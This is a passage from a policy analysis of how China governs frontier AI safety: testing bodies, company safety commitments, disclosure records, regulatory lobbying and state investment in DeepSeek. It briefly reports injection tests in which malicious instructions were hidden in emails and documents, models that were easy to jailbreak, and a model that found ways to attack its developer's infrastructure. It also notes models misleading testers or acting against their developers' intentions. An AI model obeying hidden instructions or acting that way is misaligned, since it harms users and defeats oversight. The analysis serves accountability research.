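The American and British institutes have published some of what CAICT leaves out, including the names of the models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than leading American ones and were much easier to hijack or jailbreak. The American and British tests of Kimi K3 in 2026 also showed weak safeguards.

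CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, so Chinese developers have some reason to distrust its comparisons. But its main finding of weak safeguards is hard to dismiss, because it agrees with British testing of Kimi K3 and with CAICT's own figures on coding models. Foreign testers are still a poor substitute for a domestic one, because although they can test open weights after release, they have no say over a Chinese launch and developers may ignore them.

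### A name, a delay or a right of access

The easiest step for China would be to publish a bad test result with the developer's name on it. CAICT already has the data and would not need a new law. Naming Alibaba or Zhipu as the maker of a high-risk model would show that a tester under MIIT can embarrass a company that MIIT wants to succeed. Listing only the models that passed would show much less.

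A delayed launch would be stronger evidence, but only if the state ordered it because the model had a dangerous ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026 because of cybersecurity risks, but that was the company's own decision. The CAC may have held back a model for similar reasons without saying so publicly. A delay would count as evidence only if officials explained it, or if the developer gave a credible account of what the regulator had found and what the developer had to change.

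A legal right to examine models before release would settle most of the question of what the national safety body can do, especially if its testers had their own budget and the CAC had to act on their findings. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to go further and give the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an existential risk, with strict conditions to prevent abuse of that authority.

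Several bodies could receive such powers. The CAC already controls launches, and CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have the technical experience. Asia Society expects that talks with the United States could push Beijing to concentrate frontier testing in a few of CnAISDA's members. The security services may want a role too. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Testers who answered to his ministry might well get access to unreleased models, but they would probably not publish their findings.

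## Whether companies keep the safety commitments they have signed

No Chinese tester has a clear right to examine an unreleased model, so much depends on what developers have promised to do voluntarily. Seven of the nine leading developers signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments in December 2024. Two of the seven, Zhipu and MiniMax, have also signed the stricter Seoul commitments. The evidence is fairly clear that Chinese developers publish little about the safety of their models, but it is harder to establish how much testing they do.

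### What the companies promised

Companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) made six promises:

1. They will put someone in charge of AI safety and set up a team to assess risks. They will also set their own "risk baselines", take suitable precautions when they release models openly, and manage risk from development through to use.
2. They will have experts red-team each model before they release or update it. For large models, the priorities are reasoning and decision-making, and reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
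3. They will guard training data against poisoning, encrypt users' data and limit who can see it.
4. They will protect the hardware and software that their AI runs on, stage mock break-ins to find weaknesses, and prepare a plan for responding to incidents.
5. They will publish their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where its limits are and what risks it may carry.
6. They will research frontier safety, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

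The 17 first signatories include ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and MiniMax, which signed under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Huawei and two telecom operators also signed. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first 17.

The Seoul commitments focus more narrowly on severe risks. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), 16 companies agreed to them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework was to explain how the company would measure the risks of its frontier models, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and how it would keep its models below that threshold. Each company also committed to "not develop or deploy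 a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the threshold.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined just before the Paris summit, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The American companies Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time, which brought the total to 20.

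| | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own "baselines" and need not publish them | Each company publishes the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable |
| Promise not to deploy | None | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold |
| Publication | Safety measures, model limits, possible risks and research findings | A safety framework, due by February 2025 |
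| Outside checks | General "oversight of all stakeholders"; no outside tester | Input on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including governments "as appropriate" |
| Open models | Suitable precautions on release | No separate promise |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Seoul and AIIA commitments would call for different conduct if tests showed that a new model could give an untrained person real help in making a nerve agent. A Seoul signatory should already have published how much help it considers intolerable, and would have to withhold the model if safeguards could not bring it below that level. An AIIA signatory should have found the problem before release and should warn the public, but could still release the model. If it published the weights, it would be committed to taking precautions but could decide which ones were suitable.

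Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, put more emphasis on the similarities between the AIIA and Seoul commitments. Both groups of companies promised red-teaming, openness about model capabilities, and internal structures for safety, sometimes in identical words. He concluded that the AIIA text was probably modelled on the Seoul one. He suggested that the lack of red lines may have been deliberate because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The AIIA text also covers data and infrastructure more thoroughly and includes a promise on open models, which matter more to Chinese developers.

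Nobody can enforce either set of commitments directly. Britain and South Korea, which secured the Seoul commitments, cannot punish a signatory that misses the deadline. CAICT manages the AIIA and has more informal influence over its members. As Singer points out, the backing of CAICT's parent ministry, MIIT, gives the AIIA commitments extra weight in China, where companies usually follow the government's priorities.

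Chinese law also requires some of what the companies have promised. Regulators can act against a company that fails to protect users' data or launches a public chatbot without the required assessment, whether or not it has signed a commitment. The promises to red-team models for dangers the content rules don't cover, publish safety measures and share frontier research depend much more on the companies' goodwill.

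### The follow-up in July 2025

Seven months after the signing, 18 companies disclosed how they had put the AIIA commitments into practice, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). The commitments had 17 original signatories, so at least one of the 18 companies was not among them.

The disclosures were self-reported, and a developer can truthfully say that it has a safety team, tests its models and encrypts its data without publishing any test results. They are therefore better evidence that the companies felt obliged to report to the alliance than that their models were safe.

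On 26 July, CAICT and three fellow members of CnAISDA (Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID) presented a new version of the promises at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five promises almost word for word and adds a seventh on international cooperation, public education and training.

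CnAISDA added to the sixth promise a commitment to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent such misuse in high-risk situations. But it dropped the passage on agents and robots, which referred to "uncontrollable elements" and was the closest the 2024 text came to addressing loss of control. The omission is surprising because CnAISDA's founding document discussed catastrophic and existential risks.

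AI Frontiers described the new version as a second round of commitments and reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. If DeepSeek had signed the first round but refused the second, that would be worrying, because it was by then China's best-known developer. The opposing account is that there was no second round to sign, and DeepSeek was among the companies that had just reported on the first.

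The published text supports the opposing account on the main point. The preamble names members of CnAISDA as the initiators, and these are universities, laboratories and research institutes. No company appears as a signatory, so DeepSeek is absent along with Alibaba and Tencent. Some doubt remains because CAICT promised in its announcement to work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to carry out the new framework. It most likely meant those that had signed in December 2024, but it did not say so.

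DeepSeek probably also took part in the July disclosures, since slightly more companies reported than had first signed. The claim that DeepSeek abandoned the commitments in 2025 is therefore weak, though this does not show how well it has kept them.

CAICT also said it would follow up through further disclosures and "testing and verification". Verification would be a real addition because the AIIA text does not provide for an outside tester. CAICT could use its own safety tests for this, but only if it stopped anonymising most of the results.

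### Safety results for 857 releases

The broadest measurement of what Chinese developers publish comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that the nine leading developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for safety test results that it could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the main figures:

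| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result that matches the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. The remaining 13 had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

These shares depend heavily on what counts as a release. The total averages about 95 releases per developer, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has launched. Developers often publish one model in several sizes and in versions for coding or images. If a company releases a flagship and nine smaller versions but publishes a safety report only on the flagship, its disclosure rate is 10 per cent when each version counts separately and 100 per cent when the family counts once.

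Counting by model family instead of by release would make the record look much better, but disclosure at launch would still be uncommon. The 31 results would cover half of all distinct models only if the 857 releases were reduced to 62, or about seven per developer over nearly six years. That might be a fair count of the main models from a start-up founded in 2023, but it is too low for Alibaba or Tencent. Even with 62 models, only nine, about 15 per cent, would have had a result by launch.

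Many of the 857 releases cannot count as broken promises, because nobody had signed the AIIA commitments before December 2024, and Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories. The fairest test would cover only the signatories' flagship models released since that date. The count also covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot show whether American ones do better.

A company that has not reported any tests may still have run them, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. Some companies almost certainly did, because the CAC requires an assessment before a public chatbot can launch, though that assessment mostly concerns content.

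DeepSeek released V3.2 about a year after promising to red-team its models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that it was unclear whether the company had tested the model's safety at all. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but objected that a developer has to find out when a model becomes dangerous before publishing the weights.

Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, left a smaller gap in its safety reporting for GLM-5.2. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, noted that the developer had reported no results on agent security. CAISI ran its own tests, hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents and counting how often the model followed them. Anyone can repeat such tests on an open model, but only after its release, and AIIA signatories have promised to test before then.

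A developer could keep the second AIIA promise by testing privately. In the fifth, signatories promised to tell the public about possible risks, which is harder to reconcile with 813 releases for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure. Signatories may do this through model documentation or service agreements, so a company could argue that a general warning in its terms of service is enough. If that is correct, it could keep the promise without telling users anything useful about a particular model.

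### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese developers with American and European ones. The institute, an American non-profit, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's leaders, graded the companies in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

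| Company | Signed Seoul | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Yes | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta (US) | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | Yes | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
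| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | Yes | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The scores run from 0 to 4.3. The other two areas are governance and existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems. All three Chinese companies failed existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and the best grade in that area was D+.

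The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba ranked ahead of Meta and xAI. This area includes standard safety tests, user privacy and watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated. Chinese regulators already require companies to test what their chatbots say and to label AI-generated content. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. It calls their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI.

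Z.ai's disclosure had looked more promising half a year earlier, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited the company with sharing more about how it assesses risks. By the summer of 2026 Z.ai was still more open than DeepSeek and Alibaba, and it was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. But its overall grade had slipped from D to D-. DeepSeek's fell from D to F, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. OpenAI and xAI also scored lower than before.

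The most direct finding on the Seoul commitments is that Z.ai still had no published safety framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence, almost 16 months after the deadline. At the signing, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had spoken of the "crucial responsibility" of ensuring AI safety. AI Frontiers had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, finding that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their Seoul promises.

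The index is a weak measure of whether Chinese companies keep their commitments in several ways. It leaves out six of the nine leading Chinese developers, including MiniMax, which also signed in Seoul. The experts chose their own weights, so the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful. The evidence was mostly public, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey. A company that tests carefully but does not disclose it would therefore score badly.

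Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary commitments, and they favour companies active in Western schemes. Three cover the Seoul text, the European Union's code of practice and a G7 reporting scheme. The other two record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. None covers the AIIA commitments, so Chinese companies could have kept all six AIIA promises and earned nothing in that part of the index. This bias cannot explain the failing grades in risk assessment, but it may lower the grades for openness.

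### Risk monitoring and safety teams

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform measures how models behave, not whether companies test them. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform began by tracking models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Because Concordia AI runs the tests itself, the results do not depend on what a company chooses to publish.

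In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Commercial and regulatory pressure may explain part of the difference. Developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests, and Chinese regulators already test whether chatbots refuse forbidden questions, but developers do not have to show that a model will not mislead its testers before launching it in China. CnAISDA's revision of the sixth promise added misuse and removed "uncontrollable elements", so it would not have pushed companies to close this gap.

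By August 2026 the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests may account for part of the rise, since Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. More capable models also tend to pose more risk even if their safeguards stay the same. The platform tracks foreign developers too, so the rise doesn't show that Chinese companies in particular neglected their promises, though it does show that the testing they promised had become more important since they signed.

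The first AIIA promise was to set up a team to do that testing. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, 22 months after its cloud business signed. A department can make safety work more visible and easier to fund inside a large company. But this one could be a new name for existing staff, and ByteDance may already have had a safety team.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a group-wide security team. The institute credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It also found that Z.ai had some useful procedures for responding to incidents and for reducing the dangers of models used inside the company.

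The promise to set up a team is therefore probably the easiest to keep. The power to delay a launch that the company's leaders want matters more, but signatories did not promise to give it to the team. American companies have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's safety advisory group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

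### How Western signatories compare

American companies have the better record on publishing frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in November 2025, counted at least 12 AI companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. By then, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which set a February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. Chinese signatories missed that deadline, as did others.

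Zhipu's closest Western counterpart is Mistral. Both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. Mistral's overall score was less than half of Zhipu's, although Mistral is based in Europe, where AI regulation is stricter than in the United States. Alibaba, which had not signed the commitments, did about as well as Zhipu and better than Mistral. In this small sample, whether a company had signed was a poor guide to its conduct.

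Besides publishing a framework, the Seoul promise includes setting conditions for halting development and deployment. The American evaluation group METR compared three early safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set such conditions. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models neared a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Members of the expert panel called this a "moving goalpost".

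That retreat is serious because the promise to hold back a dangerous model is the strongest part of the Seoul text and has no equivalent in the AIIA's. A company that will stop only if its rivals stop has changed what it promised in Seoul. Outsiders know about the change because the companies published both their original policies and the revisions. Zhipu has given outsiders no thresholds to compare with its conduct, so they would probably not notice if it privately relaxed its standards.

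The frameworks vary in quality. xAI set numerical thresholds, but the institute found no procedure that links crossing one to a decision about release, so the thresholds do not bind the company. American companies also have an uneven record on other promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies on eight promises they made to the American government in 2023. The scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. As with the index, the researchers could judge only what companies had made public.

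Law probably explains part of the difference between Chinese and American companies. The Future of Life Institute noted that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Chinese developers face detailed rules on content but have no comparable duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. They have mostly done what the law requires. People in the industry likewise told Graylin and colleagues that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance.

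The record on disclosure supports the view that growth outranks safety. If that view is right, companies will reveal little unless forced to, and most Chinese releases came with no public safety information. MIIT has enough influence over the alliance's members to ask for a test report with every flagship model. This wouldn't delay launches much, since the companies have already promised to test. MIIT's research institute announced further disclosures and verification in July 2025, but published results remained rare over the next 14 months.

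This evidence supports the view only moderately, because xAI and Mistral also disclose little and neither answers to Beijing. Ordinary commercial motives could explain much of the Chinese record, even if officials had no preference for growth. Evidence that Chinese officials discouraged companies from publishing would support the view more strongly, but none is public.

Some developments in December 2026 were more encouraging. When MiniMax, which had signed both sets of commitments, launched its M4 model that month, it disclosed that the model had broken published encryption schemes and found ways to attack the company's own infrastructure, according to Ma. The company said it had strengthened its defences as a result. SemiAnalysis had rarely found such disclosures about specific models. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, published a policy the same month for assessing and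 reducing the risks of its most advanced models, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do by February 2025.

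## How companies influence the rules, and how the state influences companies

Regulators could require Chinese developers to publish their safety tests, but developers also have some influence over what regulators require. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and on AI companions in December 2025. Both final versions were easier for companies to comply with, though it is harder to show that companies caused the changes. The state also has considerable power over the companies, since it invests in them, controls their access to the stock market and decides whether some of their staff may travel abroad.

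### What changed in the 2023 rules

The CAC released its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and published the final version in July. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by the legal researchers Sun and Zeng, compares the two texts. The main differences listed below come from that paper, except the one on checking users' identity, which comes from the law firm Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

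| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent the model from generating it again, within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it to the CAC |
| Scope | Services for "the public", which the CAC did not define | Services for the public in mainland China, including those from abroad; research and internal use exempt |
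| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Checking users' real identity | Required | Not required |

The change on training data mattered most to developers. A company that trains a model on billions of web pages cannot guarantee that every page is accurate, so it could not have complied with the draft. Under the final text, it has to show that it made a reasonable effort, for example by filtering out unreliable sites.

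Political content was also a difficulty because many early Chinese models were built on open foreign ones such as Meta's Llama. Llama's training data included Reddit and Wikipedia, and therefore material that China censors. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026), officials first wanted all training data to comply with the state's information controls, which would have set Chinese companies back by months. The final rules concentrated on models' public output.

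TC260 later reintroduced the controls on training data in a milder form, as sample checks in its standard for chatbots. A company can pass these checks without knowing what is in the rest of its data.

The maximum fine in the draft was only about $14,000, so removing it made little difference to a company the size of Alibaba. The measures also no longer included the threat of permanently losing a service, which would have hurt much more.

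For frontier safety, the most important change was probably to the rules' scope. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) noted that the rules no longer applied to research or to services used inside a company or industry. In 2023 this exemption mainly covered universities and firms trying out chatbots. It now also covers the far more capable models that developers use internally.

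Some changes went against the companies. The draft had asked for descriptions of training data and algorithms, but the final measures gave inspectors a right to technical and data support, which Sun and Zeng take to include access to the data and algorithms themselves. Sun and Zeng also see the security assessment for services that can influence public opinion as a counterweight to the lighter penalties. The assessment did not delay companies for long, since eleven had reportedly received approval by 4 September, less than three weeks after the measures took effect.

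### Who asked for the changes

Sun and Zeng write that several of the changes "appear attributable" to comments from industry and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies, as well as research institutes affiliated with bodies such as MIIT. This is an inference informed by their earlier article on the draft, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), which used public statements by companies and experts to work out what those groups' comments to the CAC were likely to contain.

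Lawyers who advise companies give similar accounts. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), of the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote that the CAC had substantially revised the measures in response to public feedback, though "public" includes law professors as well as companies such as Baidu. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. She is well placed to know, but the article does not link her remark to a particular company or clause.

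Another possible explanation is that officials softened the draft to help the economy, and would have done so even if no company had written to them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2022 to early 2025 a "Catch-Up Era", when the government loosened restrictions to boost growth. The release of ChatGPT had just made clear how far ahead the Americans were.

Other ministries probably pressed for changes too. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six more agencies signed the final text, including the NDRC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). All three have a mandate to promote technology or growth. Three new articles in the final text encourage innovation, the use of AI across industry, and shared data and computing. The CAC approved the measures internally on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed. Such a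 quick approval after a large revision suggests that some objections had reached the drafters earlier or came from inside the government.

These explanations are compatible. Companies and technical experts were best able to explain why nobody could guarantee the accuracy of a web-sized dataset, and the weak economy gave officials a reason to listen. There is reasonably good evidence that companies influenced the wording, but little that they changed the direction of policy.

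### AI companions and ethics committees

The rules on AI companions developed in a similar way. In December 2025 the CAC released a draft on services that imitate human personality, such as MiniMax's popular chatbot Xingye. Analysts told The New York Times that several provisions would be technically difficult. The draft would have required companies to train these chatbots only on approved information and to build emotional profiles of users, so they could step in if someone seemed likely to harm themselves.

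The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. According to Concordia AI, they limited it to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and excluded tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user talked about suicide. The final version instead requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A service with millions of users can therefore program its chatbot to respond with a helpline number and send an alert, rather than employ people to answer at any hour.

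Concordia AI had correctly predicted that the agencies would drop duties that companies could not carry out on a large scale. This suggests that Chinese regulators regularly consider whether rules are feasible for industry, but it doesn't show who raised the issue.

The same agencies made the rules on children stricter. They banned virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and now require parental consent for users under 14. Companion apps depend on young users, so companies had an interest in resisting these changes.

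Another set of rules also became tougher that month, when MIIT and nine other institutions finalised measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft required organisations to set up a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that exception. Some high-risk projects need a further review by outside experts. Unlike the CAC's filing, the ethics review takes place before there is a product, so it could in principle reach a dangerous model while a company is still developing it. Its effect will depend largely on how strict the committees are, since a company may use its own.

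### Seats in standards work

Companies have more regular influence through the committees that write technical standards. A law or regulation usually sets a general duty, and a standard turns it into numbers, such as the pass marks for chatbots. A company that helps draft the standard can explain what is technically possible and argue for a threshold that its own models already meet.

Public evidence shows that companies take part in setting standards, but not how much they influence the result. China Policy, a newsletter on Chinese policymaking, reports that Alibaba Cloud is in the group drafting a national standard for platforms that host open-source models, along with BAAI and a state standards institute. Alibaba runs such a platform, so it is helping to write a standard for its own business. China's market regulator has also worked with leading companies on general international AI standards,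 according to Xinhua. TC260's new working group on AI safety also admits outside organisations, and Concordia AI, which is not a state body, has joined it.

The companies that signed the 2024 safety commitments are also members of the AIIA, which issued them. That may help explain why each signatory sets its own risk baselines, although Singer's explanation, that the government wanted to appear welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown, is equally plausible. The AIIA has not published who proposed or opposed a limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the text was a compromise between companies and MIIT or one that companies wrote for themselves.

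### A complaint about the filing system

Companies can influence draft rules and standards, but the regulator remains unpredictable. According to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025), a paper on Chinese AI regulation published in *Science* in October 2025 included criticism from researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba. They objected that the CAC often gives companies little explanation when it rejects a filing, and asked for clearer procedures and a structured way to give feedback. They also wanted leading AI firms, which would include their own employers, to accept independent verification.

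CoinCentral's headline overstates DeepSeek's part. A team at Tongji University's law school led the paper, and Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) presents it mainly as praise for a system that promotes openness while containing risk. The features it describes include the filing exemption for developers that only publish a model. The companies' researchers seem to have supported the system's general approach and criticised how the CAC runs it.

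The filing system does not seem to be holding back many services. The CAC counted 302 generative AI services that had completed filing by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025. The total was 988 by 30 June 2026, according to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*. But a company that does not know why the CAC refused its filing has to guess what the regulator will accept, and will probably be more cautious than the written rules require.

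### The AI law

China has been discussing a general AI law for more than three years. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft to be submitted to the legislature, but its 2025 plan did not. Scholars have written several drafts of their own.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law in 2023. Sun and Zeng pointed out that, unlike the generative AI measures, it did not seem to focus on services for the public, so it could cover models that companies use only internally. A second group, which included Zhang Linghan, published a draft in March 2024. It contains special provisions for "critical AI", according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The draft itself, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, specifies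 when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse and allows developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

In April 2026 legal scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page draft, much shorter than the earlier two, which have about 30 pages each. It leaves most details to later regulations. It bans some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and treats others as high-risk. These include systems whose capacity for automated decisions or "cross-border diffusion" may cause systemic risk. That wording might cover a powerful open-weight model. Caixin reported another draft, from Zhejiang University, in October.

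Official signals on AI legislation have been mixed. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation that year. In April, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one because conditions were "not ripe" and the other because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu, a Fudan University scholar, recommended legislating in small, quick steps.

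In November, the NDRC promised faster work on a basic law. Its official Wang Ruomeng also announced separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards for a system's whole life, but gave no date. This plan resembles the Nanjing proposal, in which a short basic law would sit above more specific laws.

Developers benefit from the delay because they can keep using powerful models internally without filing them, and their liability for what others do with their models remains unsettled. But they also lose the legal certainty that a statute would bring. A company that fears lawsuits from publishers might well prefer Zhang and Yang's draft to no law at all.

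Regulators benefit more clearly from the lack of a law, because the CAC and MIIT can each keep writing rules in their own field without the risk of losing powers to the other. Reluctance inside the government may therefore explain the delay just as well as company lobbying does, and no public evidence links the delay to a company.

### Leaders and founders

Company founders sometimes have direct access to China's leaders. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng spoke at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang gathered opinions on the government's annual work report. Four weeks later he attended a symposium on private business chaired by Xi Jinping.

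These meetings are good evidence of status, but not of influence over particular rules. Liang had a chance to tell the premier what AI companies needed, but public accounts do not show him asking for lighter regulation. The leaders also benefited, because inviting a founder who had just impressed the world showed officials throughout the country which kind of company to support.

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was also at Xi's symposium, and the other founders there would have known from his experience that official favour can be temporary. In October 2020 he publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and within two weeks the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The Carnegie Endowment's account of AI policy calls the following two years the "Crackdown Era", when the party reasserted control over technology companies.

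### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan from investors in two rounds in 2026. The state's part grew sharply between them:

| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion) | Tencent and the battery maker CATL (about 10 billion each) |
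| Share of the money from state investors | 2 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Votes for outside investors | None, except for the national AI fund | None |

Some people speculated that a large state chip fund would lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but Liang led it instead, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. State investors in the second round included the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

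State money did not bring formal control of DeepSeek. The second-round investors invested in a partnership that holds 17.3 per cent of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). A company 99 per cent owned by Liang manages the partnership. The investors have a claim on the profits but no votes, according to Zheng's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* ("DeepSeek's second funding round is complete: who are the 31 investors?", 2026). IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* ("DeepSeek completes new funding round, Liang Wenfeng keeps absolute control", 2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67 per cent.

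State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in this funding round, which bought 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, so their share from the round is a little under 5 per cent. The national AI fund's earlier investment is the only outside one that carries votes. It was about 980 million yuan in a company worth 400 billion yuan, or about a quarter of one per cent, which is far too little to outvote Liang.

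DeepSeek also set the terms. Yang's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* ("DeepSeek completes its 100-billion-yuan funding", 2026) reports that the company vetted its investors, turned at least one away and told others that there was no room to negotiate. Investors received little information about the company. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. These terms suggest that Beijing was not trying to take control of DeepSeek through its shares.

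The state may get more influence from DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which China's securities regulator has to clear. According to Liu's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* ("DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding completed?", 2026), the company reportedly plans to submit its prospectus by the end of the year and list in 2027. The first-round investors also have an interest in Liang staying on good terms with the authorities, because their lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists.

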